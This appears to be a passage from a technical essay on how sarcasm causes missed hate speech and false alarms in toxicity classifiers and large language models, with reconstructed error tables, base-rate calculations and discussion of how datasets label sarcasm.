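But the same classifiers correctly labeled only 13% and 12% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 22% and 53% of sincere praise such as "I love immigrants". Röttger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained on hate speech datasets become oversensitive to the names of groups. If most posts that mention a group in a dataset are hostile, a model can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate without learning what the sentence implies.

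Friendly wording therefore makes an encoder less likely to flag a text, while a group's name makes it more likely to, and the training data determine which has more effect. This helps explain why sarcasm causes both missed toxicity and false alarms. An encoder may pass mock praise of immigrants because it sounds friendly, as Metin and Keküllüoğlu's encoders often did with Turkish examples. It may also flag a fond joke about immigrants because it mentions them.

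Training does little to correct either shortcut, because it reduces the total error on the labelled examples, and a cue that is right for 20 comments out of 21 adds little to that total. A developer could add more sarcastic examples, but some sarcasm can't be recognised from the text alone. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which tests large language models on sarcastic social media posts, gives the example "the pa welcome center is hopping today". The remark is sarcastic only if the welcome centre is quiet. One method in the test missed the sarcasm, and another tended to treat any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm, so models much larger than BERT can also depend on surface cues.

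### Sarcasm in 44,355 newspaper comments

The best evidence that sarcasm sounds friendly comes from reader comments on the website of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. For *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had 588 crowdworkers label 44,355 randomly chosen comments of up to 250 characters. They judged whether each comment had a place in a healthy online conversation and whether it was sarcastic, hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending or an unfair generalisation about a group.

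It defined a sarcastic comment as one that uses irony to mock or show contempt, or that means something other than what it literally says, and added that sarcasm can be playful or harsh. At least three people judged each comment, spending 12 or 13 seconds on average, without seeing the article or the comment being answered. They marked 4.3% of the comments as sarcastic and 7.5% as unhealthy.

Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021) ran two tests on the same comments in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*. They first measured sentiment with VADER, which looks up words in a rated dictionary, applies some rules and scores the text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). They then trained four classifiers to predict the labels.

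The table compares their best classifier, a neural network with an older design than BERT, with a BERT model that Price and colleagues trained. Both columns give the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random comment with the label above a random comment without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Price and colleagues also calculated an AUC for a single human annotator, using the combined judgement of the other annotators as the right answer.

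| Label | Mean sentiment | Annotator agreement (alpha) | AUC, Gilda and colleagues | AUC, BERT | AUC, one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | +0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Condescending | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Dismissive | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Generalisation | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Antagonistic | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
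| Hostile | −0.18 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Sarcastic comments had the most positive wording of any class, with an average sentiment of +0.10, compared with +0.04 for healthy comments. A detector that used only sentiment would on average rate them as the least suspicious comments on the site. A typical one contains no insulting words, but advises another user to write a further comment because there are still "a few right-wing buzzwords you didn't use yet". However, +0.10 is only a mildly positive average, so many sarcastic comments must have had neutral or negative wording.

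Sarcasm was also the hardest label to predict. The network's AUC was 0.57, so it ranked a sarcastic comment above a non-sarcastic one only 57 times in 100. It reached 0.81 on hostile comments despite having fewer of them (1,130, compared with 1,897 sarcastic ones), so rarity doesn't explain the low score for sarcasm.

Gilda and colleagues may have made sarcasm harder to detect by converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation. One comment that annotators marked as sarcastic reads "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!", and this cleaning removes the capitals and the exclamation mark, the only hints of sarcasm in the text itself. BERT did somewhat better at 0.64, but sarcasm was still its lowest-scoring label and the only one on which it did worse than a single annotator.

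These scores are for detecting sarcasm, not toxicity. Price and colleagues found that "unhealthy" correlated strongly with hostility and antagonism but very little with sarcasm, so a system that missed most of the sarcastic comments would not necessarily have missed much abuse. They also report slightly negative correlations between sarcasm and the other attributes, which they take to mean that annotators did not generally associate sarcasm with the rest. This interpretation goes slightly too far because they calculated the correlations only over comments with at least one of the six labels. Among these, a comment with none of the other five labels has to be sarcastic, which alone pushes the correlations down.

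### Error counts from GitHub and other sites

Several researchers have sorted a detector's mistakes by hand and counted how many involve sarcasm. In *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, Mishra and Chatterjee (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 1,597 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The comments came from discussions that moderators had locked, and human annotators had marked 102 as toxic. The researchers' best prompt asked only whether the text contained any toxicity, yes or no.

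ChatGPT caught 96 of the 102 toxic comments but also flagged 100 of the 1,495 other comments. Its recall was 94% and its precision 49%. Mishra and Chatterjee sorted the 106 errors as follows.

| Cause of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the human label | 46 |
| No explicit offensive language | 23 |
| Sarcasm and irony | 16 |
| Nuanced toxicity, such as arrogance | 6 |
| No usable answer from the model | 6 |
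| Toxicity that depends on context | 5 |
| Lengthy phrasing | 4 |

They list sarcasm among the causes of false positives, so the typical failure was a wrongly flagged complaint. But the categories overlap in practice. In one example under "no explicit offensive language", someone tells a user that he has nobody to blame but himself, which another reader might have classified under tone.

*ToXCL* shows the opposite error. Hoang and colleagues trained their system on two collections of social media posts, and it reached 82% accuracy on one, the Implicit Hate Corpus, and 90% on the other. Their error analysis lists misunderstood sarcasm and irony among the main remaining problems, along with coded terms such as "#noamnesty". They don't count the cases, but they give the example "bruh i love white people too how do i join", which the dataset labels toxic and the system missed. The word "love"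 would also get the post past the toy classifier, which scores it 0.05.

Detectors can also flag too little. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, ran Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had labelled. It cleared all 696 non-toxic conversations but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged too much, but it was tested on single comments rather than whole conversations, so the results don't show which model is better. They do suggest that a detector's tendency in one test may not predict its tendency in another.

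Rahman and colleagues also studied what makes a conversation hard to label. They had a smaller model, Ministral, label each conversation and score it on eight features, then trained a second program to predict from those scores when Ministral's label would differ from the human one. The most useful features were escalation, meaning tension that rises without overt insults, and subtle criticism. Open hostility towards a person was among the least useful. Ministral's labels mostly matched the human labels on insults and were wrong where the hostility was indirect.

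*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tries to predict which GitHub discussions will turn toxic. A Qwen model summarises how the conversation is going, and a second step makes a prediction from the summary. The best version made 8 false alarms and missed 22 toxic discussions. The researchers attributed 10 of the misses to overlooked signs of frustration or similar feelings, and 3 to sarcasm or nuanced tone. In one case, the model summarised a sarcastic exchange about the quality of a picture as "Two users discuss an image and a JSON file issue", which left the second step nothing to detect.

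A classifier can have the same weakness despite high overall scores. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on code review comments from a set of 38,761 and obtained 98% precision and 96% recall. The remaining errors included mockery, passive aggression, and technical terms that the model mistook for profanity.

Another part of their system, which rewrites toxic comments politely, treated a reviewer's suggestion to name a variable "is_disgusting_for" as toxic because of the word "disgusting". BERT-type models were already making this kind of error in 2020, so the problem has lasted through several generations of models.

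*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares a language model's toxicity labels with human ones on Reddit posts about artificial intelligence. In the communities with the most polarised views, the model missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is distinguishing strong criticism from toxicity. Sarcastic criticism tends to fall near that boundary, but so do many plain complaints, so not every error of this kind should be attributed to sarcasm.

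### Doubtful labels

In all these counts, the detector may sometimes be right and the label wrong. Mishra and Chatterjee blamed 46 of the 106 errors in their study on the annotators. If all 46 were toxic comments that the annotators had labelled harmless, ChatGPT's precision would rise from 49% to 72%. But Mishra and Chatterjee re-examined only comments on which ChatGPT and the annotators disagreed. Any comment that both got wrong still counted as a success, so this kind of check is bound to favour the model.

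The post that *ToXCL* missed, "bruh i love white people too how do i join", is a good test of the objection. According to the dataset's explanation, it implies that minorities are lesser races. Hoang and colleagues read it as a sarcastic request to join a racial group, implying that membership depends on believing that white people are superior.

But a writer who mocks such a group is more likely to be ridiculing its beliefs than sharing them, which would make this an example of the third route to error, a prejudice repeated as a joke. The writer may also be sincere and want to join. The post is hateful if the writer is sincere, and perhaps on the dataset's reading, but not if the writer is mocking racists. Nobody can tell which reading is correct without the post it replied to. This example is weak evidence that the system misunderstood sarcasm, because the people who labelled the post may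 have misunderstood it too.

*ChatGPT* (2023), an early evaluation of the chatbot on many language tasks, asked it to choose the attributes that describe "Fuddle duddle is back!", a comment from the *Globe and Mail* collection. ChatGPT answered "sarcastic", but the expected answer was "healthy". The prompt allowed several attributes, and a sarcastic comment can also be healthy, so the two answers are compatible.

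It is also unclear whether the annotators were right to leave out "sarcastic". In 1971, opposition members accused the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau of mouthing an obscenity in Parliament, and he suggested that the words might have been "fuddle duddle". The comment may well be a dig at his son Justin, who became prime minister in 2015. The annotators came from ten countries and had a few seconds for each comment, so many of them probably did not understand it.

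In other cases the label depends on the definition. One of the errors that Mishra and Chatterjee attribute to sarcasm involves a comment complaining to a developer, "thanks to you, I got ruined the world of survival". ChatGPT flagged it, but the annotators marked it as not toxic. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a study of more than 100 million GitHub comments, probably supports the annotators, since it notes that irony and impatience can be uncivil without being toxic. However, Rahman and colleagues' definition includes mocking language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. The mock thanks might do that, so ChatGPT was arguably right to flag the comment under this definition.

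Agreement between models could help identify bad labels, but it is hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues gave a second model, Qwen3, the same 898 conversations and prompt as Ministral. Their figures imply that Ministral disagreed with the human labels on about 78 conversations, and that Qwen3 agreed with Ministral on about 74 of those. Either many of these human labels were wrong or the two models share a weakness. Most of these conversations involved indirect tension, where both explanations are plausible.

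Price and colleagues' comparison with human annotators gives clearer evidence that doubtful labels are not the whole problem, since they should lower the scores of people and models alike. Annotators agreed about sarcasm roughly as well as they did about the other attributes, with an alpha of 0.34 in a range from 0.31 to 0.39. A single annotator scored 0.72 on both sarcasm and condescension, while BERT scored 0.64 on sarcasm and 0.78 on condescension.

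The method even puts the human at a disadvantage, because an annotator can only answer yes or no, while BERT can rank comments by how toxic they are. The human also had no more context than the model, so the better human performance must come from what people know about the world and about how others use irony. Some of the published sarcasm errors are surely labelling mistakes, but BERT also missed sarcasm that an ordinary reader could recognise from the comment alone.

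## Measuring misses and false alarms separately

A list of a detector's errors, like those from GitHub, shows what share of the errors involve sarcasm, but not how likely the detector is to misjudge a sarcastic comment. In Mishra and Chatterjee's test, 16 of ChatGPT's 106 errors (15%) involved sarcasm. If 15% of all the comments were sarcastic, ChatGPT misjudged sarcastic comments at about the same rate as the others.

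The same limit applies to *Echoes of Discord*, by Song, Perez and colleagues (2025). They collected 5,723 Reddit exchanges in which someone replied to a hateful comment, and trained models to forecast whether the hateful commenter would return and, if so, whether with more hate. They then took a random sample of 200 predictions from their best model, a version of BERT, and sorted the errors by cause. Rhetorical questions accounted for 49%, negation for 23%, and sarcasm or irony for 17%. Sarcasm accounted for 27% of the false alarms, in which the model wrongly forecast a hateful return, and 9% of the misses, in which it failed to forecast one.

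These are errors in predicting behaviour, which is a different task from recognising hate. The categories also overlap. Many researchers treat rhetorical questions as a sarcastic device, so on a broad definition sarcasm could account for up to 66% of the errors. Song and colleagues did not count the sarcastic exchanges that the model forecast correctly, so the shares cannot be converted into error rates.

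The Turkish test set by Metin and Keküllüoğlu, with its separate labels for hate and sarcasm, does allow that calculation.

### 479 entries in four groups

Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected their entries from Ekşi Sözlük between April and June 2026. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews or Israel, and immigrants or refugees, then opened those whose framing made hostility likely. For example, they would skip a title about Syrian cuisine but open one about an influx of Syrians. When only one sentence in a long entry was hateful or sarcastic, they kept only that sentence.

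The two researchers and a master's student from their laboratory, all native speakers, independently labelled every entry. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.76 for hate speech and 0.66 for sarcasm. The crowdworkers who labelled the *Globe and Mail* comments had reached only 0.34 for sarcasm. The three then discussed their disagreements, settled five entries by majority vote and removed four that did not fit the test. The final set has 124 entries that are neither hateful nor sarcastic, 107 of benign sarcasm, 154 of literal hate and 94 of hateful sarcasm.

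They tested two encoders, BERTurk (a BERT model for Turkish) and XLM-RoBERTa (which covers many languages). They trained each encoder separately on two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues, which made four classifiers. They trained each classifier five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. None of the classifiers saw the 479 entries during training.

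Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, classified the same entries zero-shot. The prompt defined hate speech as content that targets, demeans, threatens or encourages violence against people because of their identity, and asked for a yes-or-no label with a short reason. Every model received the title followed by the entry.

### Rebuilding the counts

Metin and Keküllüoğlu report precision, recall and accuracy but not false-positive rates, which can be calculated from the other figures. GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.819 on the 94 hateful sarcastic entries, so it correctly flagged 77 of them. Its precision was 0.566, so it must have flagged 136 sarcastic entries in total, of which 59 were benign.

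The table gives the same calculation for all six detectors. The encoder counts are approximate because they come from averages over five training runs.

| Detector | Literal hate caught (of 154) | Hateful sarcasm caught (of 94) | Benign literal entries flagged (of 124) | Benign sarcasm flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 121 (79%) | 35 (37%) | 18 (15%) | 15 (14%) |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 126 (82%) | 38 (40%) | 24 (20%) | 25 (23%) |
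| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 104 (68%) | 28 (29%) | 12 (9%) | 9 (9%) |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 101 (66%) | 30 (32%) | 17 (14%) | 29 (27%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 152 (99%) | 77 (82%) | 32 (26%) | 59 (55%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (98%) | 71 (76%) | 52 (42%) | 64 (60%) |

The encoders caught between 66% and 82% of literal hate but only between 29% and 40% of hateful sarcasm. The literal and sarcastic entries come from the same site and concern the same groups, so a change of website cannot explain the drop.

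The two encoders trained on SU-HS flagged benign sarcasm no more often than benign literal entries. For them, sarcasm caused only misses. XLM-RoBERTa trained on the Mayda data had a false-positive rate of 14% on literal tweets and 27% on sarcastic ones. The Mayda dataset has a third label, "offensive", for tweets that are rude but not hateful, and Metin and Keküllüoğlu left those tweets out. An encoder trained only on hateful and harmless tweets may misclassify posts that are cutting but acceptable. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERTurk was trained on the same data and its rate rose only from 20% to 23%.

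The large language models caught far more hateful sarcasm than the encoders did, though they too did worse on it than on literal hate. GPT-4.1 missed 2 of the 154 literal hateful entries and 17 of the 94 sarcastic ones. Its bigger problem was false alarms, as it flagged 55% of the benign sarcasm and 26% of the benign literal entries.

Models of the same type often made the same errors. Each of the four encoders missed the same 41 hateful sarcastic entries in at least three of its five runs, and all four missed 23 of these in every run. The misses included mock praise, apparent approval and implied threats. Both language models flagged the same 46 of the 107 benign sarcastic entries, many of them political comments or criticism, and at least one of the two flagged 77. A platform that acted only when both models agreed would still have wrongly flagged 43% of the benign sarcasm.

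Differences in definition don't explain these false alarms. The annotators counted any negative generalisation or exclusionary attitude towards a group as hate speech. The definition in the prompt is, if anything, narrower, so a model that applied it strictly should have flagged fewer entries than the annotators did.

The titles may have contributed to the false alarms, since the model has to judge a harmless joke under "The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians" together with that title. But benign literal entries also came with titles chosen for their hostile framing. The titles could help explain why GPT-4.1 flagged 26% of those entries, but they are a weaker explanation for the rise to 55%.

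### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

BERTurk trained on SU-HS classified 63% of the sarcastic entries correctly, and GPT-4.1 classified 62%. BERTurk missed 59 hateful entries and wrongly flagged 15 benign ones, while GPT-4.1 missed 17 and wrongly flagged 59. A platform that replaced one with the other would see almost no change in accuracy on sarcastic entries, but the errors would harm different people. BERTurk's errors mostly harm the groups that the hateful posts are about, while GPT-4.1's mostly harm people who joke or complain.

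Metin and Keküllüoğlu compare each model with itself across the two conditions. They do not rank encoders against language models, because the encoders were trained and the language models were only given a prompt. This section compares types of error, and their rounded averages are precise enough for that.

GPT-4.1 has a clearly higher F1 than this BERTurk model, 0.67 against 0.48. But F1 doesn't count the benign texts that a detector correctly lets through, so a detector can score well by flagging a lot when about half of the test set is hateful. A program that flagged all 201 sarcastic entries without reading them would have an F1 of 0.64, higher than Llama's 0.62 and well above the scores of all four encoders.

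Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on the share of entries that are hateful. That share is 55% in the non-sarcastic part of the test and 47% in the sarcastic part. If GPT-4.1 had flagged sarcastic entries at the same rates as non-sarcastic ones, its precision would still have fallen from 83% to 77%. Its actual precision on the sarcastic part was 57%, so about 20 points of the drop come from how it flagged sarcastic entries and 6 from the lower share of hateful entries.

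### When hateful sarcasm is rare

On a real platform, far less than 47% of sarcasm is hateful. If moderators ran GPT-4.1 on 10,000 sarcastic posts, of which 5% (500) were hateful, it would catch about 410 of the hateful posts and miss about 90 at the rates in the table. It would also flag about 5,240 of the 9,500 benign posts, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

BERTurk trained on SU-HS has a false-positive rate of 14.4%. It would catch about 186 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 1,370, so 12% of its flags would be right. It would also miss nearly two thirds of the hateful sarcasm.

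The next table shows how the share of correct flags changes with the base rate. The first row is the Turkish test set itself.

| Share of sarcastic posts that are hateful | GPT-4.1's precision | BERTurk's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 57% | 69% |
| 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The 5% is an assumption, and measured rates fall on both sides of it. In the Italian test set, 25% of the sarcastic tweets about Roma, immigrants and Muslims were hate speech, but those tweets came from a collection made for studying hate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets of all kinds, posted on a single day in September 2022, in samples representative of eight languages, including Turkish. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful.

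The false-positive rate would probably change as well. The Turkish entries come from threads where hostility was likely, and GPT-4.1 would presumably flag fewer jokes about late trains. The figure of 5,240 false alarms is therefore more realistic for sarcasm in arguments about refugees than for sarcasm in general. Even so, GPT-4.1's false-positive rate would have to fall from 55% to about 4%, with no loss of recall, for half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 5%.

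### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds 5,240 false alarms unacceptable can make the detector flag posts more selectively, but it will then miss more hateful posts. The number of extra misses for a given reduction in false alarms depends on how well the detector separates hateful from benign posts.

The odds ratio, used earlier to compare the Italian labels, is one way to measure this. GPT-4.1 flagged 77 hateful sarcastic entries and let 17 through, so the odds of a flag were about 4.5. It flagged 59 benign sarcastic entries and let 48 through, so the odds were about 1.2. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.7. The ratio for BERTurk trained on SU-HS is about 3.5, so the two models separated hateful from benign sarcasm about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they flagged entries. On literal entries, GPT-4.1's ratio was about ten times BERTurk's,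 so it was better at separating hateful from benign entries there.

The next table shows what would happen if an operator moved the threshold of a detector with an odds ratio of 3.5. It assumes that the ratio is the same at every threshold, which is only roughly true of real detectors. For example, a detector that catches 60% of hateful posts flags them at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Its odds of flagging a benign post are then 1.5 divided by 3.5, or about 0.43, so it flags 30% of benign posts. The last three columns apply to 10,000 sarcastic posts, of which 500 are hateful.

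| Hateful sarcasm caught | Benign sarcasm flagged | Hateful posts missed | Benign posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 400 | 630 | 14% |
| 37% | 14% | 315 | 1,370 | 12% |
| 60% | 30% | 200 | 2,850 | 10% |
| 82% | 57% | 90 | 5,370 | 7% |
| 95% | 84% | 25 | 8,020 | 6% |

The second row is BERTurk as tested, and the fourth is very close to GPT-4.1. Moving from the first row to the second adds about nine false alarms for each extra hateful post caught, and moving from the third to the fourth adds about 23. Precision is poor in every row, so the operator can choose how many errors to accept and of which kind, but can't make most of the flags correct.

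Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in real tweets, sarcastic or not. They tested Perspective API, GPT-5.1 and the most popular open classifiers for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were merely offensive and did not attack a protected group. Results were worst for Turkish among the eight languages. The best classifier's average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.02 for Turkish and 0.31 for French.

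Scores are more useful for deciding what people should read first. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In 10,000 typical tweets, 29 of them hateful, moderators who read the 320 highest-scoring would find 14 or 15 hateful ones. That is about one in every 22 tweets they read, compared with one in every 345 if they read at random.

Ranking may work less well for hateful sarcasm. In the Turkish test, all five training runs of each encoder missed between 69% and 80% of the hateful sarcastic entries that the encoder missed. Entries just below the threshold would tend to cross it in some runs, so many of these probably had low scores. Moderators working down a ranked list would then see plain hate first and might never reach the sarcastic entries.

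A model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. The prompt for GPT-4.1 asked it to pick the most likely label when it was unsure, but contained no information about how common hate speech was. In a forum where 5% of sarcastic posts are hateful, the most likely label for a doubtful post is "not hateful", whereas in the test set the two labels were almost equally likely.

Setting thresholds is becoming a practical matter because platforms are moving to large language models as Perspective API closes. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a study of how such systems treat reclaimed slurs, describes this move and explains two ways of getting a score out of a language model. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, calculates a probability from how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No" as its next word, with a cut-off of 0.5. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score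 for each category of harm, but Chance and Chang point out that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scores is not visible. Hartmann and colleagues had asked companies that sell such services for better guidance on setting thresholds.

Rewording the prompt seems to be a weak substitute. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions did.

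### How far the Turkish results can be trusted

The test has only 94 cases of hateful sarcasm, so GPT-4.1's recall of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 88%. The intervals for its false-positive rate are 46% to 64% on benign sarcasm and 19% to 34% on benign literal entries. These two intervals do not overlap, so the higher rate on sarcasm is unlikely to be due to chance.

The labels are a greater worry, because two of the three annotators designed the study and the third knew its goals. They might have been too ready to see a joke as harmless. If 10 of the 59 benign entries that GPT-4.1 flagged were actually hateful, its false-positive rate on sarcasm would fall only from 55% to 51%. It would match the 26% rate for literal entries only if 42 of the 59 labels were wrong. The annotators agreed too closely on hate speech for that to be plausible, although people from one laboratory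 may share blind spots.

The choice of material matters more for how far the figures apply elsewhere. The entries come from threads on one site, which cover three subject areas and were picked because hostility was likely. Metin and Keküllüoğlu also chose cases where hate and sarcasm were clear enough to label, and sometimes used only one sentence from a longer entry. This may make labeling easier, but it removes context that might have helped a detector.

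Language models do not always have high recall. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares several large language models with human annotators on Bengali social media posts. On average, the models missed about 37 of 46 hateful posts and 26 of 35 sarcastic ones, mostly because they chose a default answer such as "No". The samples are small, but these models flagged too few posts, while GPT-4.1 flagged too many in Turkish. Whether a model flags too many or too few seems to depend on the language, the available labels and the wording of the prompt.

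### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B are well behind the best models of late 2026. Several 2026 tests include newer models, but none uses all four combinations of hate and sarcasm, so their results are only partly comparable.

The closest study is *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,000 English text jokes and had seven volunteers label them safe or harmful. The harmful jokes were either explicit or implicit, and the implicit ones took some reasoning to understand. The same method of rebuilding counts works here. GPT-5.2 flagged about 70 of the 917 safe jokes (8%) and missed 12% of the implicitly harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged only about 8 safe jokes (1%) but missed 35%. The older GPT-4o flagged about 47 (5%) and missed 21%, so OpenAI's newer model caught more implicit harm but also raised more false alarms.

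The 8% false-positive rate was measured on safe jokes that are much easier to classify than the examples behind GPT-4.1's 55%. One of them is "I have a fear of elevators. I'm taking steps to avoid it." The annotation guideline required safe jokes to be free of sensitive themes such as race, religion and violence. This excluded harmless jokes about refugees, the kind most likely to mislead a detector.

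*Anti-AI in the Wild* uses more realistic material, 766 Reddit posts, of which people had marked 112 as toxic. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged about 32 of the 654 other posts (5%) and missed 24 toxic ones. GPT-5-mini missed only 2 toxic posts but wrongly flagged about 108 others (17%). Both models received the same definition and rules for borderline cases, so an operator who can't adjust a threshold can get much the same effect by choosing a different model. The posts aren't labeled for sarcasm, so the error rates for sarcastic ones could be considerably higher.

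Newer models also have trouble recognising satire. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, asked models to tell satirical from factual Romanian news sentences that included words from another language. Without training examples, GPT-5 mini had a macro-F1 of 69.5% and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, 68.1%. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it does not show whether a model mistook news for satire more often than the reverse. This would matter to a moderator, because a model that labels too much as satire might let hostile posts through as jokes, while one that misses satire might flag harmless posts.

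Part of the difficulty may be telling kinds of humour apart. *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026) compares models with human annotators on short YouTube videos. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on whether the humour was regular or dark only 46% to 50% of the time. They did much better at recognising stand-up comedy, with 74% to 85% agreement. Dark humour isn't necessarily hateful, but a detector that can't tell it from ordinary joking will have trouble separating benign sarcasm from hateful sarcasm.

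## How datasets label and sample sarcasm

Metin and Keküllüoğlu could count misses and false alarms on sarcastic entries because they had labelled every entry for both hate speech and sarcasm. Few datasets have both labels. Researchers usually collect sarcastic posts and hateful posts for different purposes, and they disagree about who should decide whether a post is sarcastic. These choices affect what a detector can learn and which errors a test can reveal.

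### What the author meant and what readers understood

Intended sarcasm is sarcasm as the author reports it, while perceived sarcasm is sarcasm as a reader judges it. Suppose a woman posts "Great service at the Norlander bakery again" after a good breakfast there, and two of three strangers take it as a sarcastic complaint. The post contains perceived sarcasm but no intended sarcasm. A researcher who relies on the strangers' votes would label the post sarcastic.

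For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected intended sarcasm by asking Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, plus an explanation of the sarcastic one and a plain rewording of it. One user had thanked a writer "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The user explained that the writer had accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying about a trip to Singapore, context that a stranger could not have worked out from the tweet.

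Users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,708 others. A linguist compared each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and rejected those whose explanation was unclear or unjustified. The final dataset has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others, so it excludes more than a third of the submitted sarcastic tweets but only one of the others. The tweets were labeled by the users who wrote them, but the sarcastic tweets that remain also had to make sense to the linguist.

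Oprea and Magdy also showed some of the tweets to three readers each, all of the same country and gender, and took the majority's answer.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. The 45% is high partly because there were four times as many sincere tweets as sarcastic ones, though readers saw sarcasm in only 13% of the sincere tweets. The readers also did not agree much with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

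Sarcasm detectors did far worse than the readers. The best of seven had an F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the readers, although the same design had reached 0.87 on tweets collected by hashtag. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the older datasets are biased or contain only obvious sarcasm. That may be right, but F1 also falls when the sarcastic class is small. The best detector caught 79% of the sarcastic tweets with a precision of 24%, so it also flagged more than half of the sincere ones. On a test set that was half sarcastic, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 from flagging every tweet. The fall from 0.87 to 0.36 therefore overstates how much worse the detector did on the new data, but it was still little better than guessing.

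Newer detectors perform closer to the level of human readers. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) uses the test sets from a 2022 competition whose organisers also asked authors to label their own texts. Each set has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. Five native speakers judged each text, and the researchers compared the majority's answers with the winning system's.

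| | Sarcastic texts missed | Other texts called sarcastic | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, readers' majority | 39 (20%) | 164 (14%) | 0.61 |
| English, best system | 72 (36%) | 95 (8%) | 0.61 |
| Arabic, readers' majority | 50 (25%) | 101 (8%) | 0.67 |
| Arabic, best system | 24 (12%) | 249 (21%) | 0.56 |

In English, the readers and the system had about the same F1, but the readers labeled text as sarcastic too often and the system too rarely. Abu Farha and colleagues write that people did better on both sarcastic and non-sarcastic English text, but their counts show that the system raised fewer false alarms. In Arabic, the system, not the readers, labeled text as sarcastic too often. Individual readers did worse than the majority vote, with an F1 of 0.52 in English and 0.53 in Arabic.

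The English readers missed sarcasm mostly because they lacked background knowledge. They missed 14 of the 50 sarcastic texts that depended on knowing something about the speaker and 13 of the 31 that depended on knowledge of the world, but only 1 of the 42 in which positive wording clashed with an obviously bad situation. "Biden is a great President like none other we have had" was sarcastic according to its author, but most readers and the system took it as sincere, which was reasonable without knowing the author's politics.

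When readers saw a sarcastic text next to its author's plain rewording and had to pick the sarcastic one, the majority chose correctly in 97% of the English pairs. Their difficulty with single texts was therefore mainly in judging whether the author was being sarcastic at all.

Authors can also mislabel their own texts. One marked this as not sarcastic: "Today, I lost a follower because I said I was unwell. Dontcha love Twitter." Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong. They still recommend avoiding third-party labels when an author's intention matters.

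For toxicity detection, it is also worth recording how readers interpret a comment. Oprea and Magdy suggest that author intention matters for tasks such as opinion mining, while hate speech detection has to consider how different audiences may interpret a post. If a comment mocks a prejudice and a third of its readers take it literally, the author's label alone would not show that they misunderstood it, though readers' labels alone might miss the sarcasm.

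### What a majority vote discards

When several people label a text, researchers usually keep only the majority answer. A reply that three of five people call ironic then gets the same label as one that all five call ironic.

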